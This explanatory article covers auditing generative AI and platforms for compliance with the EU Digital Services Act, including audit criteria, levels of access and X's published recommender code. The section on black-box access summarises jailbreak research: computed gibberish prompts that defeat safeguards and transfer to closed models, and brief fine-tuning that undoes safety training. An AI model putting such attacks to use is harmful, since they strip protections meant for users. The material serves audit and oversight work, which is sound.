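# How to audit generative AI for legal compliance without full access to the system

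## What a compliance audit is and who may look inside

In a compliance audit, someone independent of a company compares evidence about its conduct with a stated criterion and decides whether the company meets an obligation. Accountants have long done this with company books. Legislators have now extended the practice to the recommender systems that choose what social network users see, the systems that take down illegal posts, and lately generative AI models, which write text or make images in response to a user's request (the prompt). The main law is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. The companies that run them must pay for an independent audit every year.

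*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) takes its definition of an audit from a recent MIT Press book, which describes a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system. For legal purposes, the standards matter most. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 200 questions about an election and finds a wrong polling date in six of the answers. The auditor can't use this evidence to judge compliance until someone has stated how many wrong answers are too many, for which kinds of question and in which languages. That statement is the audit criterion, the test the system must pass for the auditor to call it compliant.

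A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and it lacks a criterion for legal compliance. Developers use benchmarks mainly to compare models. A model that scores 94% on a safety benchmark may be better than one that scores 90%, but the score alone doesn't show whether 94% is enough for the law, or whether the benchmark's questions resemble anything that people in the EU ask. Once a criterion exists, an auditor can use the score as evidence. The word "benchmarks" has a second meaning in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the rulebook for DSA audits. There, it refers to the standards a company uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor must base the audit criteria on them.

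A regulator's investigation can end in a penalty and has no fixed length. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the European Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October, and fined it 200 million euros in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. No legal deadline applied at any stage. An audit under the DSA, by contrast, takes place every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and does not itself lead to a fine. The Commission uses it as one of several sources of information.

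### Who audits, and what each may see

Under the DSA, the statutory auditor is a firm that the company hires and pays. Article 37, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large services to undergo audits "at their own expense and at least once a year". Letting a company choose its own auditor is an obvious weakness, and the delegated regulation contains several safeguards against it. Before hiring a firm, the company has to check the firm's independence, including whether it has sold the company advice or software related to the matters under audit. Even a one-off test of the company's moderation system for internal purposes can count against the firm, though work on the company's financial accounts need not. The company may not influence the firm's choice of methods, tests or evidence.

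On paper, the statutory auditor may see more than any other private outsider. Before the audit starts, the company hands over a description of its internal controls (the processes and tests by which it monitors its own compliance), with present and past measurements, and an explanation of its algorithms. It must then give access, without undue delay, to "all data necessary for the performance of the audit", and to its IT systems, testing environments, staff and premises. The list names neither model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) nor source code, so an auditor who wants either has to argue that it is necessary for the audit. If the company disagrees, the two sides follow the dispute procedure in their contract.

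The Commission can investigate without a contract. PPC Land reports that designation gives it investigative powers over the functions behind a service and, where applicable, any related system.

Researchers who pass an official vetting can use Article 40 of the DSA to request internal data from a very large service for work on the risks that the law covers. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and campaign group, is using this route to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers without vetting have a right only to data that is already public, and even that can be hard to get. According to eucrim, a European law journal, the Commission found X (formerly Twitter) in breach for failing to give them effective access.

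Campaign groups and journalists often have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and look at outputs, as an ordinary user can. That can be enough to find something serious. According to a news report on LexisNexis (2026), the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate published an estimate on 22 January 2026 that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had generated three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days. A statutory auditor can use an estimate like this to decide where to look, but it is not a compliance audit, because it measures the scale of a harm without testing whether the company met any particular duty.

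### The duties under audit

Article 34 of the DSA, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), obliges very large services to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks. These are harms to society that stem from the service's design, its algorithms or the way people use it. They include the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, fundamental rights, minors and people's mental well-being. The company must assess these risks every year, and before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 obliges it to reduce the risks it has found through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The yearly audit under Article 37 covers both duties, the rest of the same chapter and any voluntary codes the company has joined.

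An audit of Article 34 largely examines how diligently the company assessed its risks. The auditor looks at how the company found them, whether it took account of regions and languages, what sources it relied on, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor can check much of this from a well-kept file. Article 35 is harder to audit that way because it requires measures to be "effective", so the auditor has to compare how the company dealt with a risk before and after it introduced a measure. For example, a memo describing a filter meant to stop a chatbot from undressing people in photographs is poor evidence that the filter works.

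The delegated regulation distinguishes two kinds of audit procedure. A "test" is a measurement, experiment or other check. A "substantive analytical procedure" is an assessment of information, such as design documents or logs, from which the auditor infers risk or compliance. For every duty, the auditor must test the company's internal controls and use substantive analytical procedures to assess whether the company complies. Tests of compliance itself, including tests of an algorithm, are compulsory only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary, so an audit firm could pass a chatbot under the articles without sampling its answers.

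The preamble supports the opposite view. One recital (a numbered paragraph of the preamble), written in October 2023, already deals with chat functions built on language models. Under the preamble, the auditor should first assess the company's controls, choose tests based on how robust those controls are, and combine several methods, especially where the controls are weak. The methods should also include tests of the system, for instance in a simulated environment. An auditor who skipped these tests would have to justify the omission, but recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and are not binding on their own.

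The European Commission's regulation requires audit evidence to be "relevant and sufficient" to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion, and reliable in the auditor's professional judgment. The conclusion needs a "reasonable level of assurance", defined as high but not absolute. The regulation sets no minimum number of prompts, tolerable error rate or level of statistical confidence. It does require the auditor to choose the sample size and method without interference by the company, and to aim to minimise the risk of missing a relevant error or omission in what the company has supplied. The sample must also be representative, taking into account, where appropriate, the whole audited period, changes to the service, personalisation and groups such as minors. The audit report must justify these choices. Because the auditor still decides the number of prompts, one audit firm could send a chatbot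 200 and another 20,000, and both could defend their choice.

One argument for this looseness is that the same regulation covers shops, video sites and search engines, and a fixed number would suit hardly any of them. But it also means that readers cannot assume two positive conclusions mean the same thing, although comparable audits were one of the Commission's stated aims.

### How generative AI came under these rules

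The DSA became law in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI has since come under the law's strictest tier, both as a feature of a platform that was already designated and as a service designated in its own right.

Grok is the leading case of an added feature. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X over it. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials are examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, such as the spread of manipulated sexual images that may include child sexual abuse material. They are also examining whether X made a separate risk assessment for Grok before deployment and sent it to the Commission. At the same time, the Commission widened an older investigation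 into X's recommender systems.

According to MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok*, the legal question is less whether X could have prevented every harmful image than whether the harm was foreseeable and whether X dealt with it before launch. Sexual deepfakes were a well-known danger of image generators by then. A breach can cost up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land's list of the main DSA decisions up to the end of August 2026 includes no outcome in the case. An auditor can check the charge that X lacked a risk assessment more easily than the charge that it did too little to reduce the risks, because the first depends on whether a dated document exists and the second on behaviour.

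A feature like Grok could in principle fall under two EU laws, the DSA and the AI Act, because the AI Act also regulates AI models. Under *Recital 118* of the AI Act, a model embedded in a very large platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's risk-management framework, and authorities should presume that the corresponding duties of the AI Act are met unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains in its introduction that courts and authorities read a law's articles in light of its recitals but are not bound by them. The presumption still makes the DSA audit more important, because the company may not have to demonstrate separately that an embedded model complies with the AI Act.

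The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts in part by searching the web. The designation rests on 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI declared this figure, which counts only users of the search function. The newest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

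It is unclear how much of ChatGPT an auditor must examine, because many conversations with it involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation does not appear to separate the product's functions. Snapchat's case was similar. Its designation rested on its social network, not its messaging. They see an argument that the chat function is a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess under Article 34 in any event. That reading fits both the wording of the article and the product, in which searching and chatting share one text box. But the argument is untested, and a company that preferred a narrow audit could dispute it.

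OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The first audit report on ChatGPT may arrive as late as about January 2028, because under the delegated regulation the audited period begins four months after the company receives notice of its designation, and the auditor has a year from that period's start to complete the report. Companies then have three months to publish it, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, so outsiders may have to wait until the spring of 2028 to read it.

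### The American counterpart

In the United States the duty to hire an outside auditor is newer, and for the largest companies it so far rests partly on promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they have since accepted. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. This order is awkward because a company may have its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor would check it against.

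Several states have gone further. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws, summarises their statutes. Illinois has the firmest, SB 315, which requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules for access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and an auditor can check their conduct against it. California has mostly worked on establishing the auditing profession. SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone outside it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 so far only orders a study of licensing.

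Federal law may come to require audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI supports the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress.

### Closed systems and changing answers

Whichever law applies, an auditor of generative AI is likely to be unable to inspect some or all of the system. Diakopoulos calls black-box access the minimum for an audit of a model. White-box access, to internals such as code and weights, allows checks that prompting cannot replace, such as whether a little further training would remove a model's safeguards. In practice, a statutory auditor may well get something in between, such as documents, interviews and a test environment that the company has set up. A flawless result in that environment is worth little if the public uses a different system. The delegated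 regulation addresses this risk by defining a "misstatement" by the company to include an omission or error, deliberate or not, in the test environment itself.

The other difficulty is that the system can answer the same prompt differently each time. A chatbot typically chooses its words partly by chance, so a prompt that brings a harmless answer once can bring an illegal one later. A different word in the prompt, an earlier turn in the conversation or a fresh web search can also change the answer. Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of giving a forbidden answer each time it gets a certain prompt, and each try is independent. An auditor who asks ten times has about an 18% chance of seeing that answer at least once. Reaching 95% takes 149 tries for that one prompt in one language.

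Each difficulty makes the other worse. With the full logs, an auditor could count how often the forbidden answer reached real users. Without them, the auditor has to estimate that number by sampling answers one at a time from a system the company controls.

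## Turning a legal duty into a claim that can be tested

From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to electoral processes. An auditor can't test that duty as it stands. One auditor might take it to mean that the chatbot must give voters the right polling date. Another might accept the minutes of a company meeting about elections as sufficient evidence. The two could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot without either making a mistake.

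The European Commission's delegated regulation requires the auditor to design the audit before carrying out any procedure, and to describe in the report the audit criterion for each duty. The auditor must also state, in numbers or in words, a materiality threshold, the point beyond which the company's failings would change the conclusion. If the methods change during the audit, the auditor must describe the change in the report. But the regulation doesn't supply the criteria, and in the first round of audits the company under audit often supplied them.

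### Who sets the criterion

Nineteen companies published their first DSA audit reports at the end of 2024. Daniel Holznagel reviewed most of them in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* to see how the auditors interpreted the law, and found very little interpretation. In its report on Facebook, the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) copied the text of the DSA as its audit criteria and added "management's definition" of an unclear term where Facebook's owner, Meta, had supplied one.

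The DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. Platforms must also suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook defines "frequently" as at least seven infringements in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour geographical block. Holznagel calls this benchmark surprisingly friendly to infringers. He found no place in the Facebook report where EY offered its own interpretation of the law or objected to Meta's.

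An audit on these terms can establish whether Facebook answers complaints within the 72 hours Meta chose as its target, but not whether 72 hours is timely. If Meta had chosen 30 days, it could have passed by answering within 30 days.

The auditors say the law gives them no settled benchmark. EY wrote that many obligations "needed to be supplemented" by the audited company's own legal determinations, benchmarks or definitions, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. EY's report on YouTube, published by Google, lists "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks" among Google's responsibilities.

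The delegated regulation partly supports this position, because it has auditors define their criteria "on the basis of" the company's information, including benchmarks. Deloitte, which audited LinkedIn, notes that the final text dropped the suggestion that auditors may substitute their own criteria for management's. An auditor who dislikes a benchmark can still comment on it and conclude "positive with comments". This approach is also arguably fairer, because an accounting firm that makes up its own legal standard could fail a company for breaking a rule that no regulator has adopted.

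Holznagel argues that Article 37 of the DSA tells auditors to assess compliance with the DSA, not with the company's reading of it. He thinks the company's benchmarks may determine the metric, such as hours, but not what the law means. He concedes that auditors would then disagree more, as lower courts do, but considers this useful because competing readings help everyone work towards a shared one. His argument is the better one, because "on the basis of" does not mean "identical to", and a criterion that the company can set wherever it likes barely tests compliance. FTI Consulting showed that auditors can do more when it audited X. It ran specific readability tests to decide whether X's terms and conditions were in "clear, plain, intelligible" language, and it disclosed the benchmark.

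The results are also hard to compare because companies define the same legal terms differently. The DSA requires the setting for changing one's recommender system to be "directly and easily accessible". The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that Pinterest defined this as a pop-up at first, and later two clicks through the settings. Snap defined "easily accessible" as "available to all users", a definition that a setting six menus deep could also meet. TikTok's definition is blacked out.

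All of this comes from the first round of reports, and companies have published newer ones since. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) presents a searchable library of them, where anyone can check whether a company has changed a definition from one year to the next.

### From a risk to a scenario

To write a criterion, an auditor has to turn a phrase like "mental well-being" into something observable. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) propose a four-step method for this in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, with TikTok as their main example. The method is built on risk scenarios, which are short descriptions of how a particular harm would come about. They published it before the Commission's audit rules existed and meant it to go further than a compliance audit, which they feared would check only whether a company had done a risk assessment.

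To plan the audit, the auditor first finds out how the platform makes money, who uses it and which separate products it contains. TikTok, for example, has separate recommenders for its "For You" feed, the page of accounts a user follows and search suggestions, so a finding about one may not hold for the others. The auditor also brings in people who know the risk, including researchers and representatives of the groups affected.

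Next, the auditor defines scenarios, specifying for each the affected party, that party's relevant characteristics, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect on society. In the TikTok example, the "For You" feed shows too many videos about self-harm to a user in their early twenties who is going through a personal crisis, which may worsen a general mental health crisis among young adults. One systemic risk can yield dozens of scenarios, so the auditor has to rank them. Meßmer and Degeling sort them into "high" and "normal" priority according to how many people the harm affects, whether anyone can reverse or remedy it and what the platform already does about it. They reject the common method of multiplying probability by severity because they consider it too subjective, even cynical, to put a number on damage to someone's self-esteem.

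The third step is to develop measurements. The auditor compares possible measurements by how much of the scenario they can detect and how difficult they are to carry out. For the self-harm scenario, the auditor could collect TikTok's search results for related terms over 30 days. This would indicate how much such material is on the platform, but not whether the feed recommends it to anyone. A survey of 1,000 users could identify harm that people feel, though not its cause. The auditor could also set up sock-puppet accounts, which imitate users and record what the system shows them. These accounts would pose as people aged 18 to 25, scroll for an hour a day and pause on videos about depression.

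Meßmer and Degeling think that the search data and the survey together could be enough. That seems doubtful for a compliance audit, because neither isolates the effect of the recommender, which is the part the company controls. The sock puppets come closest to isolating it, but the auditor still has to define "excessive". If an account sees 120 videos in its daily hour, or 1,680 in two weeks, and 42 of them show self-harm, that is 2.5%, or three a day. TikTok would pass with a limit of 5% and fail with a limit of 1%, and more data would not help the auditor choose between them. The auditor has to argue for a limit, for instance from clinical research or from what the feed shows to an account that never pauses on such videos.

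In the last step, the auditor evaluates the results against the scenario and writes a report detailed enough for someone else to repeat the audit. Repeating it shows whether a later fix worked. Meßmer and Degeling warn that if the audit counted videos by hashtag, the platform could ban the hashtags, and the count would fall while users posted the same videos under new ones. A criterion based on what the videos show is harder to satisfy this way.

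### A worked example: how to vote

The same five parts work for a chatbot. A voter, perhaps a first-time voter or one living abroad, asks a chatbot how to vote. It gives the wrong registration deadline, the voter misses the real one, and if this happens often enough it affects turnout. From this scenario an auditor could write the following criterion:

*In each official EU language, at most 1% of ordinary questions about how to vote get a materially false answer during the audit period.*

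No regulator has set this limit; it is an illustration. Nearly every phrase in it is a choice that another auditor could make differently.

"Ordinary questions" excludes attempts to trick the chatbot. The best source of ordinary questions is a sample of what users really asked, which requires the company's logs. Without logs, the auditor may use the questions that election authorities answer on their websites, but these are tidier than what people type. A user is more likely to type "can i still vote if i moved last month" than a well-formed question about changes of municipality. The auditor also has to decide whether to count answers given without a web search, since ChatGPT's designation is based only on its search users. For this criterion both kinds of answer should count, because a false deadline does the voter the same harm.

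The auditor should define the unit carefully because the chatbot's answers vary. Suppose every question has a 1% chance of getting a false answer each time it is asked. If the auditor asks each question once, about 1% of the answers are false, which puts the chatbot at the limit. If the auditor asks each question ten times and fails any question that gets a false answer, about 9.6% of the questions fail. The wording above allows both ways of counting, so the auditor should add that each question is asked once, in a new conversation.

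"Materially false" could mean that a voter who relied on the answer might lose their vote or cast an invalid one. This would include a wrong polling date but not a misspelt minister's name. The auditor would check answers against the election authority's rules as they stood on the day. Refusals are harder to assess, because a chatbot that sends every voter to the official website would pass with a false-answer rate of 0%. That may be a sensible policy for elections, but it is a different service from answering correctly, so the auditor should report the share of refusals separately or set a limit for them too.

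The 1% limit doesn't come from the law, which specifies no acceptable error rate. If EU users asked two million such questions before an election, the limit would allow 20,000 false answers. One way to justify a threshold is to ask the same questions of the sources voters would otherwise use, such as an official telephone line or an ordinary search engine, and require the chatbot to do no worse. If the company's own benchmark is 3%, the auditor should explain why that is or isn't good enough. The limit applies to all such questions, not just those in the audit set, so an error rate slightly below 1% in the sample doesn't prove compliance.

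The words "in each official EU language" prevent good results in widely spoken languages from hiding bad ones in smaller languages. Suppose the error rate is 0.5% in 23 of the 24 official languages and 12% in Maltese. An auditor who asks equally many questions in each language and pools the results gets an error rate of 0.98%, and the system passes. Setting a separate limit for each language exposes the problem, but requires 24 samples instead of one. Countries that share a language can also have different rules. Germany and Austria differ on postal voting, so a question about it in German has no single right answer until the auditor specifies where the voter lives.

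The choice of period raises a similar problem. Say the chatbot gives false answers 10% of the time in the two weeks before an election and 0.5% of the time in the other 50 weeks. An auditor who asks the same number of questions every week gets a yearly average of 0.87%, even though the chatbot failed when people needed it. The delegated regulation requires the audit report to document any limited period in which the company didn't comply. Here it would be better for the criterion itself to apply the limit separately to the four weeks before each vote.

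Even then, the criterion covers only one scenario. A chatbot could pass it and still produce fake videos of candidates on request. To draw a conclusion about election risks as a whole, the auditor needs several such criteria and has to explain which scenarios they don't cover.

### Outcomes or process

The 1% limit is an outcome criterion. A process criterion for the same duty might require the company to test its chatbot's answers about voting before every national election, correct material errors within 48 hours, and keep records of the tests and corrections.

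There is a good case for process criteria because Article 34 is mostly about diligence and an auditor needs little access to the model to check whether the company meets them. The company fully controls its own procedures but only partly controls whether the model's answers are right, since a government could move a polling date at short notice. Process criteria can also cover rare events that a sample would almost certainly miss, such as a fake video that spreads the night before a vote.

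But the measures under Article 35 have to be effective, and records alone can't show that. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commission's position in its child safety case against Meta is that platforms must demonstrate effectiveness in practice, although the DSA prescribes no specific measures. An outcome criterion fits that arrangement because it leaves the company free to choose its methods. Holznagel's legal argument is that an auditor who reviews only procedures has assessed the company's attempt to comply, not its compliance. The main drawback of an outcome criterion is that a company can tune its system to the metric, as in the hashtag example.

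An audit of both articles needs both sorts of criterion, because a company can meet one and fail the other. If the company tests before every election and 6% of answers are still false, the testing isn't an effective measure, however well documented it is. A company that never looked into the risk has not done what Article 34 requires, even if only 0.4% of answers are false, which may be acceptable for now.

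### When the definition settles the result

Article 28(2) of the DSA bans platforms from showing users advertisements based on profiling, the automated analysis of their personal data, when the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The audits of Facebook and Instagram based "reasonable certainty" on the age the user states. Meta showed no advertisements at all to users it identified as minors, and both services got a positive result. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this definition "effectively circumvented" the technical assessment.

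Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 minors on a platform have entered an adult's date of birth. An auditor who relies on stated age examines only the other 700, finds no profiled advertisements and reports no violations. But the platform's own software has flagged 200 of the 300 as probably under age, and the platform still shows them profiled advertisements. If a flag counts as reasonable certainty that a user is a minor, there are 200 violations. The stated-age definition counts none of these, and would count a violation only if the platform ignored the dates of birth users entered.

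A user's stated age is weak evidence of their real age. In April 2026, the European Commission (2026) provisionally found that children under 13 could join Meta's services with a false birth date and that Meta had no effective controls to check it. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta ‘doing very little’ on age restrictions*, the Commission cited evidence that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 use Instagram or Facebook. The case concerns keeping young children off the services, not advertising, but it involves the same stated birth date.

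Meta's reading has a basis in the text. The article refers to what the platform is "aware" of, and its next paragraph adds that platforms need not process additional personal data to work out who is a minor. But Meta already had other evidence of users' ages. According to The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law*, Meta has described combining stated age with AI assessments to find users who may have lied, and its internal tests indicated that it stopped 96% of teenagers who tried to change their age to over 18 on Instagram. A definition that included what Meta already knew would arguably have needed no new data.

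EY also audited YouTube, where it reported checking that the service used "various data sources and inputs" to sort minors from adults, but it published no accuracy figure. EY therefore tested the same clause in two ways, and its positive conclusions about the two companies mean different things.

An auditor can catch a definition like this before testing starts by trying it on a case that the law is plainly meant to cover, such as a 14-year-old who gave a false birth date but whom the company's own software has flagged as a child. If the definition counts that user as an adult, the auditor needs a different one.

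## Deciding what access to ask for

An auditor who has chosen a criterion can work out what evidence they need. To find out how often a chatbot gives voters the wrong deadline, the auditor needs its answers. To find out whether a platform shows profiled advertisements to users whom its own software has flagged as children, the auditor needs the flags and the advertising records, which test accounts would not reveal. The criterion also helps the auditor justify each request, since the DSA requires the company to provide only the data "necessary" for the audit.

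### From the chat window to the model weights

The public interface is the app or website that everyone uses. An auditor who types questions into it tests the complete product, including its filters, web search and hidden instructions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares this to crash-testing a car. The company doesn't have to reveal any secrets, but the auditor can't tell how often real users get a bad answer, or whether the model or a filter caused it. Testing by hand is also slow, since asking 400 questions in each of the 24 official EU languages means 9,600 conversations, which would take 160 hours at one a minute.

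With a programming interface (API), the auditor's software can send those questions in an afternoon. Some APIs also return the probability that the model gave to each word. If a forbidden answer is a single word with a 2% chance of appearing, the auditor can see that probability directly instead of estimating it by asking the question many times. Companies limit access to such details because they help competitors imitate the model. The main risk for the auditor is that an API may lack the consumer app's filters or web search, so it makes sense to repeat a few hundred of the questions in the app and compare the answers.

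Logs record what users asked and saw. An auditor can use them to count how many voters got a false deadline, but not to learn how the system will handle a future election or feature. Logs may also lack the characteristics that the criterion mentions. Cen and Alur give the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software. Auditors there may not infer an applicant's race or sex, so they have to leave out everyone who didn't state it. The main drawback of sharing logs is the loss of privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts. The company can instead run the auditor's query itself and hand over only the totals, but then the auditor can't check that the query covered all the data.

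An auditor can learn from documents and staff why a system behaves as it does. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it. They also warn that the same design and data can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor can't tell from documents alone how the finished system behaves. Companies guard the training procedure because, in Cen and Alur's view, it is arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product.

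An auditor may not learn much from documents alone. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He says auditors "need access to people, primarily".

Source code shows which rules and signals a system contains. It usually doesn't include the learned weights or many of the settings, and an outsider can't confirm that it is the code the company runs. Companies worry about revealing code to competitors and to spammers, who could use published moderation rules to avoid detection.

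Access to model internals lets an auditor see the weights and the values the model computes while it answers, and often train the model further. An auditor can use this access to search for inputs that break a safeguard, or to check whether the model still has a dangerous ability that the safeguard hides. Anyone who obtained leaked weights would have the whole model and could remove its safeguards. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) recommends security clearances for auditors who see the internals of highly capable models.

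Deeper access doesn't replace the simpler kinds. For example, an auditor who has a model's weights but not its logs doesn't know how many voters the model gave a false deadline.

### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than sending prompts to a system and reading its outputs. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the prompts that a chatbot might get, so testing can find failures but can't rule them out. The auditor's choice of prompts also biases the result. A company that knows the test can correct the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because its explanations tend not to match its reasoning.

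An auditor with access to the model's internals can use stronger methods. A program can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for a prompt that defeats a safeguard. Such prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would rarely think of them. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had first developed on open models. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means briefly training it further. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

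A model's internals can even provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If prompting turns up no examples, the auditor may have missed them. But if a classifier trained on the model's internal activations can't tell conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect.

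How much this matters depends on the legal duty being audited. If a gibberish prompt produces a false polling date, auditors learn little about what happens to voters, who don't type gibberish. But the same kind of prompt matters a great deal in an audit of a filter against sexual deepfakes, because some users will work hard to defeat the filter and share what worked.

Cen and Alur come closest to a reply. They think full access is often unnecessary and that every auditor should get at least black-box access, though they agree that black-box tests can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The same black-box test works on different companies' systems and keeps working when a company changes its model's design. If a legal duty concerns only outputs, the auditor doesn't need to know how the model produces them. But Cen and Alur go too far in calling the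 results of such tests "guaranteed" to match the system's behaviour in practice, because a company can treat an auditor's account differently from a customer's.

In both papers, the level of access depends on the question under audit, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues are more convincing on safeguards that people will attack, while Cen and Alur are more convincing on ordinary use.

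Casper and colleagues also answer the objection that deeper access is too dangerous. Auditors could, for example, work with the model in a secure room at the company's offices without being able to take it away. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities on similar terms. They add that employees may be a greater risk to secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

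The other option is remote queries, in which the auditor submits a program, the company's servers run it on the real model, and the auditor gets back only the results. In one version, the auditor first develops the program with complete access to a mock model. Such an interface is hard to design safely because some results would let the auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. The auditor also has to trust that the company ran the program on the right model, though cryptographic proofs may eventually solve this problem.

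For the voting criterion, an auditor could reasonably ask for an API that matches the public app, a sample of users' real questions about voting with names removed, and the company's own election tests. The model's weights would add little. For a deepfake filter, the auditor should ask for a test environment in which the filter can be switched on and off, because that shows how many forbidden images the filter stops. If 1,000 attempts produce 300 forbidden images with the filter off and 30 with it on, the filter stops 90% of them. The auditor couldn't calculate this from outside, where only the 30 would be visible.

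### What the published code of X reveals

X voluntarily published much of the code of its recommender system in 2023 and updated it in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used this release to find out how much an auditor can learn from partial source code. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one had inspected source code directly, and that one didn't concern a recommender.

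The release runs to roughly 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer start with the finished "For You" timeline and trace each decision back to the code and data behind it, which they call a backwards walk. They first list the components that X has publicly described as live or new, such as Grok. They then start at the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each component. They use a reachability check to set aside any code that the current product never calls. In the remaining code, they trace every signal until they find its source or establish that the release doesn't contain it. Finally, they classify each component and record every missing source as a dead-end.

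The reachability check prevents false accusations. X's 2025 update rebuilt the timeline but left three older sequences of code in place. This older code refers to 36 settings that the release no longer defines, including an exemption for verified authors and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Without the check, an auditor could have accused X of hiding these settings, even though the published product no longer uses the mechanisms they belong to.

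The classification has four classes. A Class I component is fully inspectable because the release includes both its logic and its values. For a Class II component, the logic is visible, but X sets the values elsewhere. For a Class III component, the auditor can see that the code calls an outside service or model and what the call returns, but not how that service or model works. For a Class IV component, the auditor can see only its name.

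For example, X might rank a reply by an author with a paid blue checkmark for a viewer who doesn't follow that author. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and drops any more than 48 hours old, a rule anyone can read in the published code (Class I). A ranking model called Navi, which isn't in the release (Class III), then predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a repost. The system combines the predictions using weights, which are all zero in the published code because X sets the real ones elsewhere (Class II). It then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the score. These multipliers are also only default values. If X uses 0.5 for both in production, 25% of the score is left.

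Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, where code that the current product uses depends on something X hasn't published. Several involve "evergreen" posts and videos, which X selects and gives extra ways to reach the timeline.

| Missing from the release | Class | What an auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Navi, the main ranking model | III | How it scores posts, and how much a checkmark or a Grok label counts |
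| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model | III | Whether and how it ranks posts |
| The service behind interest-similarity scores | III | How a viewer's interests affect ranking |
| Settings and data for the reputation score | II | How an author's reputation affects ranking |
| The prompts and model behind Grok's labels | III | How Grok arrives at a label |
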